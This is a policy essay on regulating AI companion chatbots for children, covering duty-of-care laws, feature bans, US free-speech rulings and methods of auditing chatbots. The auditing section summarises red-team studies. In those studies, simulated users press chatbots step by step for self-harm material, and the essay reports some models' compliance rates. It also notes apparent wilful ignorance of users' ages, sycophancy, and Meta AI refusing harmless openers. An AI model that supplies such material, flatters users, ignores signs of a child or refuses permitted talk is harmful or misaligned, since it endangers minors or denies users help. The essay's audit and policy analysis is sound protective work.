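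Under the code, the provider of a generative AI system must assess the risk that the system will produce restricted material, meaning sexually explicit content, self-harm material or instructions for violence. Suitably qualified people must do this in writing, using a method the provider can defend as reasonable. They must consider the users' ages, how many of them are children and the product's design features.

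The obligations depend on the result. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages, control access and monitor whether the controls work. If it is medium, the provider can choose between age checks and safeguards against harmful output, which it must test and update regularly. Platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, must also require their customers to comply.

The weakness is that the provider has to rate the risk of restricted material, so a chatbot that never produces any could apparently be rated low risk even if it encourages a lonely 14-year-old to give up on friends. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the code has few relational measures, though they think the Commissioner could add some through guidance on risk assessments.

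Parliament went further on 25 November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill. The bill covers AI chatbots along with social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Companies must protect users from "seriously harmful material and conduct", according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026). *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) says the bill raises penalties to 5% of global revenue and aims to let injured users sue. It mentions no change to the existing code, which appears to remain in force.

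In October, Australia's House of Representatives added an amendment on chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that it covers conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships. The amendment applies only when both parts are present, whereas New York prohibits emotional appeals to minors whether or not anyone becomes dependent. Tying the feature to the harm makes the Australian wording fairer to harmless products but harder to enforce, because an inspector cannot see dependence in a test account.

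### Loyalty as well as care

A company can take reasonable care and still have interests that conflict with the user's. A fiduciary duty addresses this by requiring loyalty, as the law already does of doctors, lawyers and investment advisers. Erickson argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) that companies should owe the same duty when they design chatbots to act like trusted advisers. The chatbot would have to put the user's interests ahead of engagement, protect what the user confides and disclose conflicts. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the chatbot would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans.

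North Carolina legislators have considered a "duty of loyalty" for chatbots, according to *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids*. This would deal with hidden ranking more directly than a duty of care, because an undisclosed payment would itself be a breach.

Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot be loyal by placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot. He finds it harder to say what loyalty requires when users want something that may harm them. Under the duty he suggests, a chatbot would refuse to help with self-harm but would still discuss vaping, with a warning. Companionship is harder than either case. Doctors have professional standards for when to end a treatment, but no profession has worked out when a chatbot should encourage someone to talk to it less.

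### Vague duties and self-assessment

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to combine a duty of care towards minors with safety evaluations and public results. In its November 2026 article, it argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to abandon, and that companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group says OpenAI could probably have found the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before release if it had been subject to a duty of care and mandatory risk assessments. That is plausible, but Common Sense Media found the failures by testing, without any duty in place. The duty would add an obligation to fix them.

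Critics object that companies won't know what the duty requires. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, argue that the Australian bill's definitions are too broad and that a right to sue invites frivolous lawsuits. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, responds to a related worry about small companies by arguing that courts judge reasonableness in context and would be unlikely to hold a start-up to the same standard as a large company. This flexibility is an advantage, but it also makes the outcome of a case harder to predict.

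Self-assessment is a more serious problem. The company chooses the method, holds the logs and earns more when people keep talking. Fraser and colleagues accept that assessments can turn into box-ticking and that close cooperation with a regulator gives industry a chance to capture it. There is some reason to worry about capture in the United States, where technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt key products, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

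Lawsuits provide an outside check only after harm has occurred, and only if the company can pay. Character.AI, which faced claims over several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to remain in use under licence.

Courts would still have to examine design features under a duty of care. To decide whether a company was careless, a judge or jury compares its conduct with what a reasonable company would have done. Under one common American test, they weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the injury it would prevent. If the precaution is removing a feature, someone has to estimate how much harm the removal would have prevented. A legislature needs the same evidence for a ban, but under a duty of care the parties have to produce it again in each case.

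Claimants already argue this way. *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (Ruggeri, 2025) describes the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the family argues that ChatGPT's friendly, compliant persona was a deliberate design choice that put engagement ahead of safety. Courts that accept such arguments will gradually build their own list of suspect features. Legislation may speed this up. CHILD USA, a child-protection group, sees recent chatbot bills as reinforcing the standard of care in liability cases, so New York's list could influence a court in a state that has no list.

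### A duty with a list inside it

Some drafters have already combined a duty of care with a list of features. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) has a section on design features "deemed to have negative behavioural impacts", which suggests that even Australia does not rely on the duty alone.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, sets a duty of reasonable care towards minors and has a state agency write minimum standards. A chatbot must pass an evaluation against those standards before release, after every substantive change and at least once a year. The agency assigns the evaluator, pays it from a public fund and requires the company to hand over whatever systems and data the evaluator needs. The tests include long conversations with simulated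 minors, which can reveal behaviour that appears only after many turns. Meeting the standards, or following industry norms, does not prove that the company took enough care.

The bill also makes companies liable for injuries they cause even if they took all reasonable care, so the duty of care would make little difference to an injured user. Its main use would be to let the state act before anyone was injured.

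A rebuttable presumption is another way to combine a duty of care with a list of features. The law would list certain features, and a company that used one would be presumed to have breached its duty unless it showed, for instance with a controlled experiment, that its version was reasonably safe. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data. The presumption in New York's January bill concerned whether the chatbot had contributed to an injury, rather than whether a feature was safe.

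The choice of features would still matter. In the earlier example of 200 products, a presumption based on the feature with 50% specificity would require the makers of 90 harmless products to justify them, compared with 18 at 90% specificity. In both cases, 2 harmful products lack the feature. The general duty has to cover them too, so the law can't treat the absence of listed features as a defence.

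A presumption works best for features that can be turned on or off, such as login streaks. Sycophancy fits better in the evaluator's tests, because a presumption would require the parties to agree first on how much is too much. Small companies may not have enough users for a convincing experiment, and a large company could run several and submit only the most flattering result. To limit selective reporting, regulators could require companies to register each experiment in advance. They could also let small companies rely on results from similar products.

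## The objection that feature rules restrict useful functions and protected speech

A ban on listed features and a duty of care would both push companies to remove or weaken parts of their chatbots. Business groups object that children and adults would lose useful functions. Free-speech lawyers object that many of these "features" consist of words, which American governments have little power to restrict.

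### Useful tools that the rules would catch

The Business Council, an association of New York employers, set out the first objection in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of New York's bill. The Business Council points out that the bill's broad definition covers homework tutors, language-learning apps, accessibility tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants, none of which it thinks pose the dangers of a companion chatbot. New York's 2025 law is much narrower, covering systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unsolicited questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The Business Council wanted the state to see how that law worked before passing another.

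It gives everyday examples, such as a shopping assistant that could not have told a minor "I found three options for you" because the bill banned first-person pronouns, and a mental-health check-in tool that could not have asked "How are you feeling?" It says the twelve-hour limit on memory would also have affected account preferences and accessibility settings. The Business Council adds that pupils whose families cannot afford a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew AI tutors.

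The signed law, S9051B, dropped the pronoun ban and the right of injured users to sue. But it keeps the restrictions on opinions, emotional questions and memory, and it still has no exemption for education.

Ambrose (2026) makes a broader complaint in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Ambrose argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills introduced on chatbots copy rules that already worked badly for social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and outright bans. ITIF also advises against time limits, which illustrate the problem well because a one-hour limit applies equally to a pupil revising chemistry and one talking to a simulated boyfriend.

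Yet Ambrose praises a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, for letting parents set time limits and switch off rewards and push notifications. So the objection is mostly to the government making these choices for every family. ITIF also supports disclosure of paid content and measures for conversations where a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

Both organisations are close to the companies that would have to comply. The Business Council represents employers, and ITIF generally favours light regulation of technology. The Business Council's memo gives no figures for how much pupils gain from AI tutors, so it is better evidence of which products the bill covered than of what children would lose.

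### A homework tutor under New York's law

Suppose a 13-year-old using an AI maths tutor tries to add a half and a third by summing the tops and the bottoms, and gets two fifths. A week later, the tutor remembers this and starts with a similar problem. When she gets it right, it tells her "I think you did a great job on that answer", which is another of the Business Council's examples. A good human tutor would do much the same.

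S9051B restricts the use of health or personal information from an earlier session. Whether trouble with fractions counts as personal information is debatable, but a note that the girl has dyslexia probably would. The praise might breach the clause on personal opinions, and also the clause on flattery if the answer was only average.

The law's exemption for "technical assistance" might cover a tutoring chatbot, but only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. It would not cover ChatGPT, or a maths tutor that could respond when a student mentioned being bullied. The drafters can't have wanted to exempt a tutor only if it is unable to help a child in trouble.

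The adult opt-in addresses the overbreadth objection for adults, but they must pass an age check to use it, and it does not help a 13-year-old. The Business Council objects that such checks require companies to collect sensitive data about everyone. The signed law reduces that risk by requiring a more private option. Ambrose instead proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device and that apps be required to check for it. Adults would not have to do anything, but apps would treat a child as an adult if the parents had not set the flag.

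Adjustable defaults would help the tutor most. Under JCOTS's proposal, a parent could turn memory on for a minor's account, whereas New York reserves the listed features for adults. But some parents will never find the setting, and a single switch for all memory would let the tutor recall the girl's parents' divorce as well as her work on fractions. A separate setting for school progress would be better, if the company can keep the two kinds of information apart.

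A company could also follow New York's rules and keep much of the tutor's value. The tutor could choose the next exercise from a record of completed ones, and it could say "Correct, you found a common denominator first", which describes the work without offering an opinion. The loss would be fairly small. The greater danger is that a small firm, fearing the law's penalties, decides it is cheaper to turn away everyone under 18.

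An exemption for all educational products would be too broad. Teenagers often start with schoolwork and move on to personal matters in the same chatbot, as Common Sense Media has described, and companies could market any general-purpose chatbot as a tutor. A better exemption would cover certain uses of memory, such as tracking a pupil's progress, however the product is marketed. The overbreadth objection is a good reason to redraft New York's law, but not to forgo rules on features altogether.

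### When the feature is made of words

The speech objection is harder to answer by redrafting the rules. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. A court first asks whether a rule restricts speech. If it does, the court asks whether the rule depends on what the speaker says.

A rule that depends on the topic or message of speech is content-based and faces strict scrutiny. The state must show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and most such rules fail. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise at night, faces intermediate scrutiny. The state needs an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Courts can also block a law for vagueness if an ordinary business could not tell what it forbids.

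In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had shown only a correlation with harm. Evidence of harm from chatbot features is still thin, as JCOTS concedes, so a state would have trouble defending a content-based rule.

Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford, argues in *Regulating platform risk and design* that laws on "design" or "risk mitigation" are often ways to suppress speech that legislators cannot ban directly. She starts from what she calls "lawful but awful" speech, which the law protects although most people find it offensive or harmful. Suppose a legislature tells platforms to reduce the risk that their design contributes to eating disorders. A platform can show teenagers fewer posts on the subject. It doesn't know how many are too many, so it also removes news reports and advice from people who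 have recovered, even though the law never mentioned them.

For evidence, Keller asked a customised version of ChatGPT how to comply with the draft Kids Online Safety Act. The chatbot listed nine categories of speech to keep from children, several of which the Constitution protects. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a law requires. Keller argues more convincingly that a company's own staff could plausibly read the text the same way.

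Her argument applies at least as much to a duty of care as to a list of features, because a company under that duty has to guess how much caution is enough. It also applies more directly to chatbots than to social media. S9051B forbids a chatbot to give a 16-year-old a personal opinion on whether eating meat is wrong, although the same teenager can read hundreds of opinions about it in newspapers. A cautious company might stop the chatbot from discussing the subject at all.

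Keller accepts that rules on privacy, security and interoperability can regulate design without restricting speech. The main reply to the speech objection builds on that distinction. In its *Amicus Brief NetChoice v Bonta SB 976* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that feeds built to maximise engagement respond to users' behaviour and not to the message of a post. EPIC adds in a separate summary that a platform that removes racist posts is probably expressing a view, unlike one that tracks users and shows them whatever similar people spent the most time on. By the same reasoning, a memory store, a notification scheduler and a login streak are functions, and a streak, for example, works the same way whatever the user came to discuss.

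### How courts have classified design features

Courts have accepted this distinction for some features and rejected it for others. Most of the rulings concern two California laws. SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts "addictive" feeds and sets defaults for minors on social media. The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, covers online services that children are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both. The rulings on these laws are preliminary, which means the courts decided what to block while the cases continue.

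| Case | Feature at issue | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 976 | Notifications at night and during school | Speech, content-neutral | Blocked in 2024; California did not appeal |
| SB 976 | Number of likes on a post | Speech, content-based | Blocked in 2025 |
| SB 976 | Private accounts by default | Content-neutral | Allowed |
| SB 976 | Personalised feeds | Depends on how each feed works | Allowed |
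| Design code | Assessing and reducing children's exposure to harmful material | Speech, through "proxies for content" | Blocked |
| Design code | Harmful uses of children's data; dark patterns | Too vague | Blocked |
| *Garcia* | A chatbot character's replies | Not shown to be speech "at this stage" | Case proceeded, then settled |
| Los Angeles trial | Infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay, beauty filters | Negligent design or operation, according to the jury | $6 million in damages; Meta appealed |

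#### Feeds, notifications and like counts

In *SB 976 ND Cal Opinion* (2024), Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California reasoned that a feed can express its maker's view if people design it to do so. He thought it was hard to say what message a feed conveys if it is designed only to maximise time on the platform, since it promotes posts whether or not the company likes them. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit largely agreed in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), holding that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, and that NetChoice had not supplied enough information about its members' algorithms.

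A chatbot company that writes a detailed character for its model and trains the model to follow it resembles an editor, while one whose model became sycophantic because training rewarded whatever users liked resembles a platform running an engagement feed. Davila similarly suggested that an AI algorithm reflects human choices less and less as it learns from data without supervision. If courts extend this reasoning to chatbots, a company's free speech claim will be weakest for the behaviour it least intended. But a court would need to know how the company trained the model, which an outside audit cannot show.

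Davila treated notifications differently, finding "little question" that they are expressive. SB 976 barred social media companies from sending them to minors overnight (midnight to 6 a.m.) or during the school day (8 a.m. to 3 p.m.), Missoula Current reports. Davila considered the rule content-neutral because it applied to every topic, but he still blocked it because it covered too few companies. For example, it let ESPN wake a child with the news that a favourite team had won a championship but barred Facebook from sending the same message.

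A ban on night-time notifications that applied only to chatbots would face the same objection. The state could answer that "I miss you" from a companion chatbot disturbs a lonely teenager more than a sports score does. That may well be true, but the argument depends on what the message says, so a court might treat the rule as content-based. A limit on night-time notifications from all apps would be easier to defend.

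The two courts disagreed about like counts. Davila thought they had little expressive value. The Ninth Circuit held that a law letting a platform show a post but not its number of likes restricts speech because of its content, and that California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. That holding weakens the claim that streaks are purely functional. A counter reading "12 days in a row" is also a number on a screen, so a ban on displaying it could face strict scrutiny. A ban on giving users in-app currency for logging in twelve days in a row looks safer because it restricts a reward.

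The requirement that minors' accounts be private by default survived. It limits who can see and respond to a minor's posts, whatever the posts are about.

#### California's design code

The design code originally required companies to assess and reduce the risk that children would encounter harmful material. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that companies could not do this without judging "content or proxies for content". Keller cites that ruling to support her argument. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the ruling in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, while noting that privacy protections not based on content are often constitutional. The speech objection therefore does not come only from industry.

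In the latest ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (12 March 2026), the Ninth Circuit kept the block on provisions about children's data and dark patterns because they were vague. The lower court had rejected NetChoice's free-speech challenge to them. The provisions forbade using a child's data, or dark patterns, in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. The judges noted that this could mean anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and that one child's reaction might make a company liable.

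Both sides claimed some success. NetChoice says that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. The law firm Cooley notes in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) that several of the most consequential provisions are still on hold. But the court lifted the block on the act as a whole and on its age-estimation rule, and sent the case back to the lower court. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could remove the vague terms and keep the substance, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina omit those terms. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026), Common Sense Media adviser Ariel Fox Johnson sees the 2025 and 2026 rulings as a guide to drafting.

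The guide leaves lawmakers few options. A law that lists forbidden words is clear but probably content-based. A law that instead forbids whatever harms a child's well-being may be too vague, as may some versions of a duty of care. Rules that specify a function precisely, such as how long a company may keep personal information, avoid both problems. Federal courts in New York are outside the Ninth Circuit, so they need not follow these decisions, though they may find the reasoning persuasive.

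#### A chatbot's words in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the closest case on chatbot personas. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that a chatbot character inspired by *Game of Thrones* had caused his death. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the company compared its characters to non-player characters in video games and argued that the First Amendment barred the suit.

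In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the case to continue. Courthouse News quotes her finding that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She said listing other media that courts protect was not enough, because the question was how a chatbot resembles them.

Conway's ruling was narrow. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a news report published by Middle Tennessee State University. The parties then settled, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

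Critics thought the ruling was wrong even on its own terms. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, says it "misses the mark" because the characters communicate in words. On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because statistical methods produce it. That argument is weaker for a chatbot's persona than for its unplanned sentences, because the company designed the persona.

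Even if courts decide that chatbot output is not speech, users still have a right to receive information, which bears on New York's age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks on pornography sites in Texas, but that case concerned material that states may keep from minors. New York requires age checks for some material that minors are generally entitled to read, such as a chatbot's opinion about a poem.

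#### The 2026 social media trials

The social media trials tested design features differently, because juries had to decide whether companies had been careless. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley G.M. sued over the effect of Instagram and YouTube on her mental health. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Focusing on design helped them avoid Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post.

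On 25 March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). According to Mealey's, the suit also accused the companies of failing to warn users of the risks, which a company could fix by adding a warning and leaving the feature in place.

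The verdict does not settle whether the features are speech, because a jury decides whether the facts support a claim and judges decide whether the Constitution allows it. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as "product design defects". An expert quoted in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* says the verdict could be challenged on grounds including editorial discretion and the difficulty of proving cause in someone with earlier trauma.

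The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The appeal may produce the first authoritative answer on whether the design theory holds. A second trial that month never took place because YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled and the teenage plaintiff dropped his case against Meta (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). By 28 October, jurors were hearing another case, against Meta and Snap (Euronews, *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms*, 2026). The features at issue include endless scrolling (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*).

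Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's words, but a chatbot generates its own. A company that defends a reply as its own protected speech would find it awkward to also argue that the reply came from someone else. People suing over chatbots may therefore have less need to separate design from content to get past Section 230, but they will still face First Amendment defenses.

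### How separable each feature group is from speech

Memory is the easiest of the four groups to separate from speech. A rule can limit what a company stores, and for how long, without referring to any opinion or message. New York's memory clause is more open to a speech challenge because it restricts the use of information, which stops the chatbot from asking how a grandmother's operation went. It also singles out health and personal information, which a court might treat as a content-based distinction. A limit on storage would be easier to defend in court, but an outside tester could not confirm that the company had deleted anything.

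Notifications and login streaks can be partly separated from speech. Legislators can limit when notifications arrive and how many a company may send, provided the rule covers other apps that cause the same disturbance or the state can justify the difference. They can probably also ban rewards for consecutive logins. When a chatbot pressures users to stay as they say goodbye, a rule requiring a clear exit button regulates the interface, but a rule against "please don't go" forbids a particular message.

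The strength of the objection to rules on hidden ranking depends largely on whether they change the order of results or only require disclosure. An order to rank sources differently could interfere with editorial judgement, unless the ranking only follows users' behaviour. Disclosure rules compel companies to speak, and Davila blocked the part of SB 976 that required platforms to publish how many minors used them. Courts are more lenient towards factual disclosures in commercial speech. A label saying that a seller paid for a product to appear fits that category well, and ITIF supports disclosure of paid content. A duty to explain why a chatbot preferred one newspaper to another would be harder to defend.

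Persona is the hardest feature to separate from speech. A legislature can restrict a menu that offers the chatbot as a "girlfriend", or perhaps require a notice that it is a machine, but the rest of a persona is mostly what the chatbot says about itself, the user and the world. Most of New York's list covers such statements, including the clauses on opinions, emotional appeals, flattery and claimed relationships. Unless courts decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, the state will probably have to show that these statements cause serious harm to minors, and that no milder measure, such as a default that parents can change, would prevent it.

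## How well outsiders can measure the features without inside access

A state that wants to defend a rule on personas or any other design feature will need to show that it can measure the feature. Researchers have developed several ways to do this without a company's cooperation. These methods work well for features that are either present or absent. For tendencies such as flattery, they can usually show which products are worse, but the exact rates depend on who or what does the grading.

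### Walking through an app by hand

The simplest method is the scripted walk-through that Rauh and colleagues used on five companion apps. They started with a list of more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let users customise a character. Annotators answered a fixed set of questions, such as whether the subscribe button was larger than the decline button.

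| What the annotators recorded | Annotations | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, missing or delayed information | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| Lopsided, restricted or missing choices | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Other dark patterns, outside the set questions | 89 | 11 | 12% |
| Humanlike presentation | 171 | 5 | 3% |
| Stereotypes and erotica | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Bugs and poor model performance | 65 | 0 | 0% |

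Rauh and colleagues give a total of 575 annotations, although these categories add up to 567. The average rate of disagreement was 6%.

The annotators seldom disagreed about what was on the screen. Most of their disputes over dark patterns were about whether an ordinary sales technique had become manipulative. They disagreed, for example, about rewards for inviting friends and a character's grateful message after a purchase. A rule that names a feature, such as a daily login reward, should therefore be easier to enforce than one that forbids "manipulative design".

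The 6% figure makes the method look a little more reliable than it is. It counts only the disagreements that remained after each pair of annotators had compared notes, so it doesn't measure how often one overlooked something the other had spotted. An inspector working alone would miss more because no one else would be there to catch those oversights.

The return visits after 4 and 25 hours revealed features that a single session would not have shown. Three of the apps rewarded users the first time they opened the app each day. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and the tester had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

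Paradot had 58 annotated instances of humanlike presentation and Linky had 18, but these counts don't measure danger, because an app with more screens and longer character profiles gives annotators more to record. The results also depend on the tester's account, which was registered as a man interested in women. A different user might have seen different characters.

A more serious problem is that the sessions were short. Rauh and colleagues say they could not fully explore memory or the features that users unlock at higher levels, or observe behaviour that emerges over longer use. Dependence would develop under these conditions. As a partial check, they searched 13,984 Google Play reviews for descriptions of the same behaviours and found that the apps differed from one another in ways similar to those seen in the sessions. This gives the inventory some support, although people who write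 reviews are not typical users.

### Automated accounts

Software can hold far more conversations than a person. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity act on signs that a user is under 13. The companies' policies bar children under 13, though Google admits those with a parent's consent.

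For each experiment, a program opened a private browser window, took control of the mouse and keyboard, and typed messages as a child might. Some messages stated the child's age or school year, while others only hinted at it, for instance with a simple sum or a mention of Peppa Pig. After each message, the program asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end, it asked for a short poem about dogs to check whether the chatbot had blocked the user.

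The team ran 1,050 experiments over about 86 hours. When a single message disclosed the child's age, the chatbots correctly guessed that the user was under 13 in 93% of cases. They were right in 19% of cases after a single hint and in 42% after six hints in the same conversation. Yet in 720 experiments with a simulated child, no chatbot blocked the user. In two of those experiments, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult.

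Figueira and colleagues then built their own chatbot on Google's Gemini 3 model and instructed it to end the conversation once it was confident that the user was under 13. It did so in 59 of 60 experiments where the child disclosed an age. Companies could therefore add this safeguard without much difficulty, at least for children who are honest about their age.

All the sessions were logged out, because a separate account for each experiment would have meant creating 1,050 accounts. But some protections work only on accounts. *Online Harms AI Audit*, a Canadian technical brief by Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), reports, for example, that OpenAI's age prediction uses signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is used. The experiments show that a child can use these chatbots without an account, but they don't measure how well the companies protect a child who has one.

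Figueira and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may be wilfully ignorant of children's ages. The chatbots were less willing to guess when the user seemed young, and some wrote in a childish style while estimating that the user was older. In one conversation, ChatGPT worked out that a user born in July 2020 was five, then said the user was really 16. A company might have designed its chatbot to avoid recognising children, but a language model can also get a sum wrong. An outsider can't tell which happened without seeing the company's instructions and training methods.

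Repeated tests can sometimes reveal a hidden filter. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied how Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini handled questions about the 2024 elections in Europe and the United States. They changed one element of a question, such as "EU election" to "US election", and asked it several times to see whether the chatbot became more likely to refuse. A refusal in stock wording suggests that a separate filter triggered it. The code of Copilot's web page also suggested that Microsoft had added such a filter in May 2024. An auditor could test a companion app the same way by changing only the user's stated age and checking whether the character stops flirting.

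However, automation carries a legal risk. Wang and colleagues warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated use of their websites. A law that relies on outside audits should protect the auditors.

### Testing the app and testing the model

Many researchers send their questions through the API, the interface for software developers, instead of the app. Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways, and tested Meta AI only as an app because it had no public API. In each of 420 conversations, one language model played a determined user who started harmlessly and pressed step by step for harmful material. The topics came from a Canadian bill and included self-harm by children. A second language model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied.

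| Chatbot | Full compliance through the API | Full compliance in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

ChatGPT looks much safer in the app than through the API, but the comparison is flawed. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the app's filters or the different models caused the gap. For Gemini and Claude, the differences amount to three conversations out of 60 each, which could easily be chance.

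Meta AI's low figure also needs careful interpretation, because its app blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly in response to the harmless opening message. A product can score well by refusing to discuss a subject at all, but that would not help a teenager who wanted to talk about self-harm.

Kirgis and colleagues made a similar comparison for delusions. Research assistants pasted messages from a simulated user into ChatGPT by hand, 20 per conversation, while software ran the same scenarios through the API. With the older GPT-4o model, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app did somewhat worse than the API. Researchers therefore can't correct API results with a standard adjustment.

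Auditors can also build a copy of the chatbot. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) explain that a copy is cheaper to test but a poor guide to the real product unless the auditors know the underlying model, the system prompt and any extra filters. Harvey and colleagues consider the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo a good candidate because its underlying model is public and testers may be able to extract its system prompt. Kirgis and colleagues would prefer companies to provide an API that behaves as much like the app as possible. That would make large tests affordable, though someone would still have to check by hand that the two matched.

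#### Results that change from one test to the next

Repeating a test on the same product can give a different result. Steel and colleagues tried most attacks three times. In 27% of the combinations of product, language and target, the chatbot fully complied on at least one attempt but not all. The share was 50% for Gemini and 5% for Claude's API version. Some of this variation came from the simulated user, which wrote new messages each time, but passing a test once is still weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

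Companies also change their models, so a yearly audit could easily describe a version that is no longer in use. Google released a new version of Gemini partway through the Canadian audit, and the team repeated the API tests. The overall rate of compliance changed little, from 58% to 62%. But 4 of 12 attacks involving self-harm succeeded against the new version, compared with 10 of 12 before, and all 6 attacks involving cyberbullying succeeded, compared with 1 of 6. Kirgis and colleagues compared results for GPT-5 obtained two months apart through an API connection with the same name. In August harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio had roughly reversed.

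#### A crisis hotline as a test case

The Canadian results also allow a small test of a visible safety feature, the mention of a crisis hotline or similar resource. The chatbot supplied the harmful material in 3 of the 49 self-harm conversations that included such a resource, compared with about 13 of the 35 that didn't.

An inspector who treated a missing hotline as a warning sign would catch 13 of the 16 harmful conversations, a sensitivity of 81%. Of the 68 other conversations, 46 included a hotline, so the specificity is 68%. That is good enough for deciding which transcripts to read first, but not for passing a chatbot simply because it gives out a hotline number. The conversations were also determined attempts to get dangerous material, so the figures may not apply to ordinary users in distress.

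### Benchmarks for social behaviour

A benchmark sends the same set of messages to many models and scores the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns, including sycophancy and humanlike behaviour, but its messages are synthetic. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted real users' messages for *EUDAIMONIA*, so they searched 1.4 million English-language conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, looking for opening messages that led to replies their design code prohibits. They also had language models rewrite other messages to make such replies more likely. The benchmark has 969 messages and covers nine prohibited behaviours, including flattery, claims of emotion and hooks that prolong the conversation. Several of these resemble clauses in New York's law, so *EUDAIMONIA* is a plausible starting point for enforcing it.

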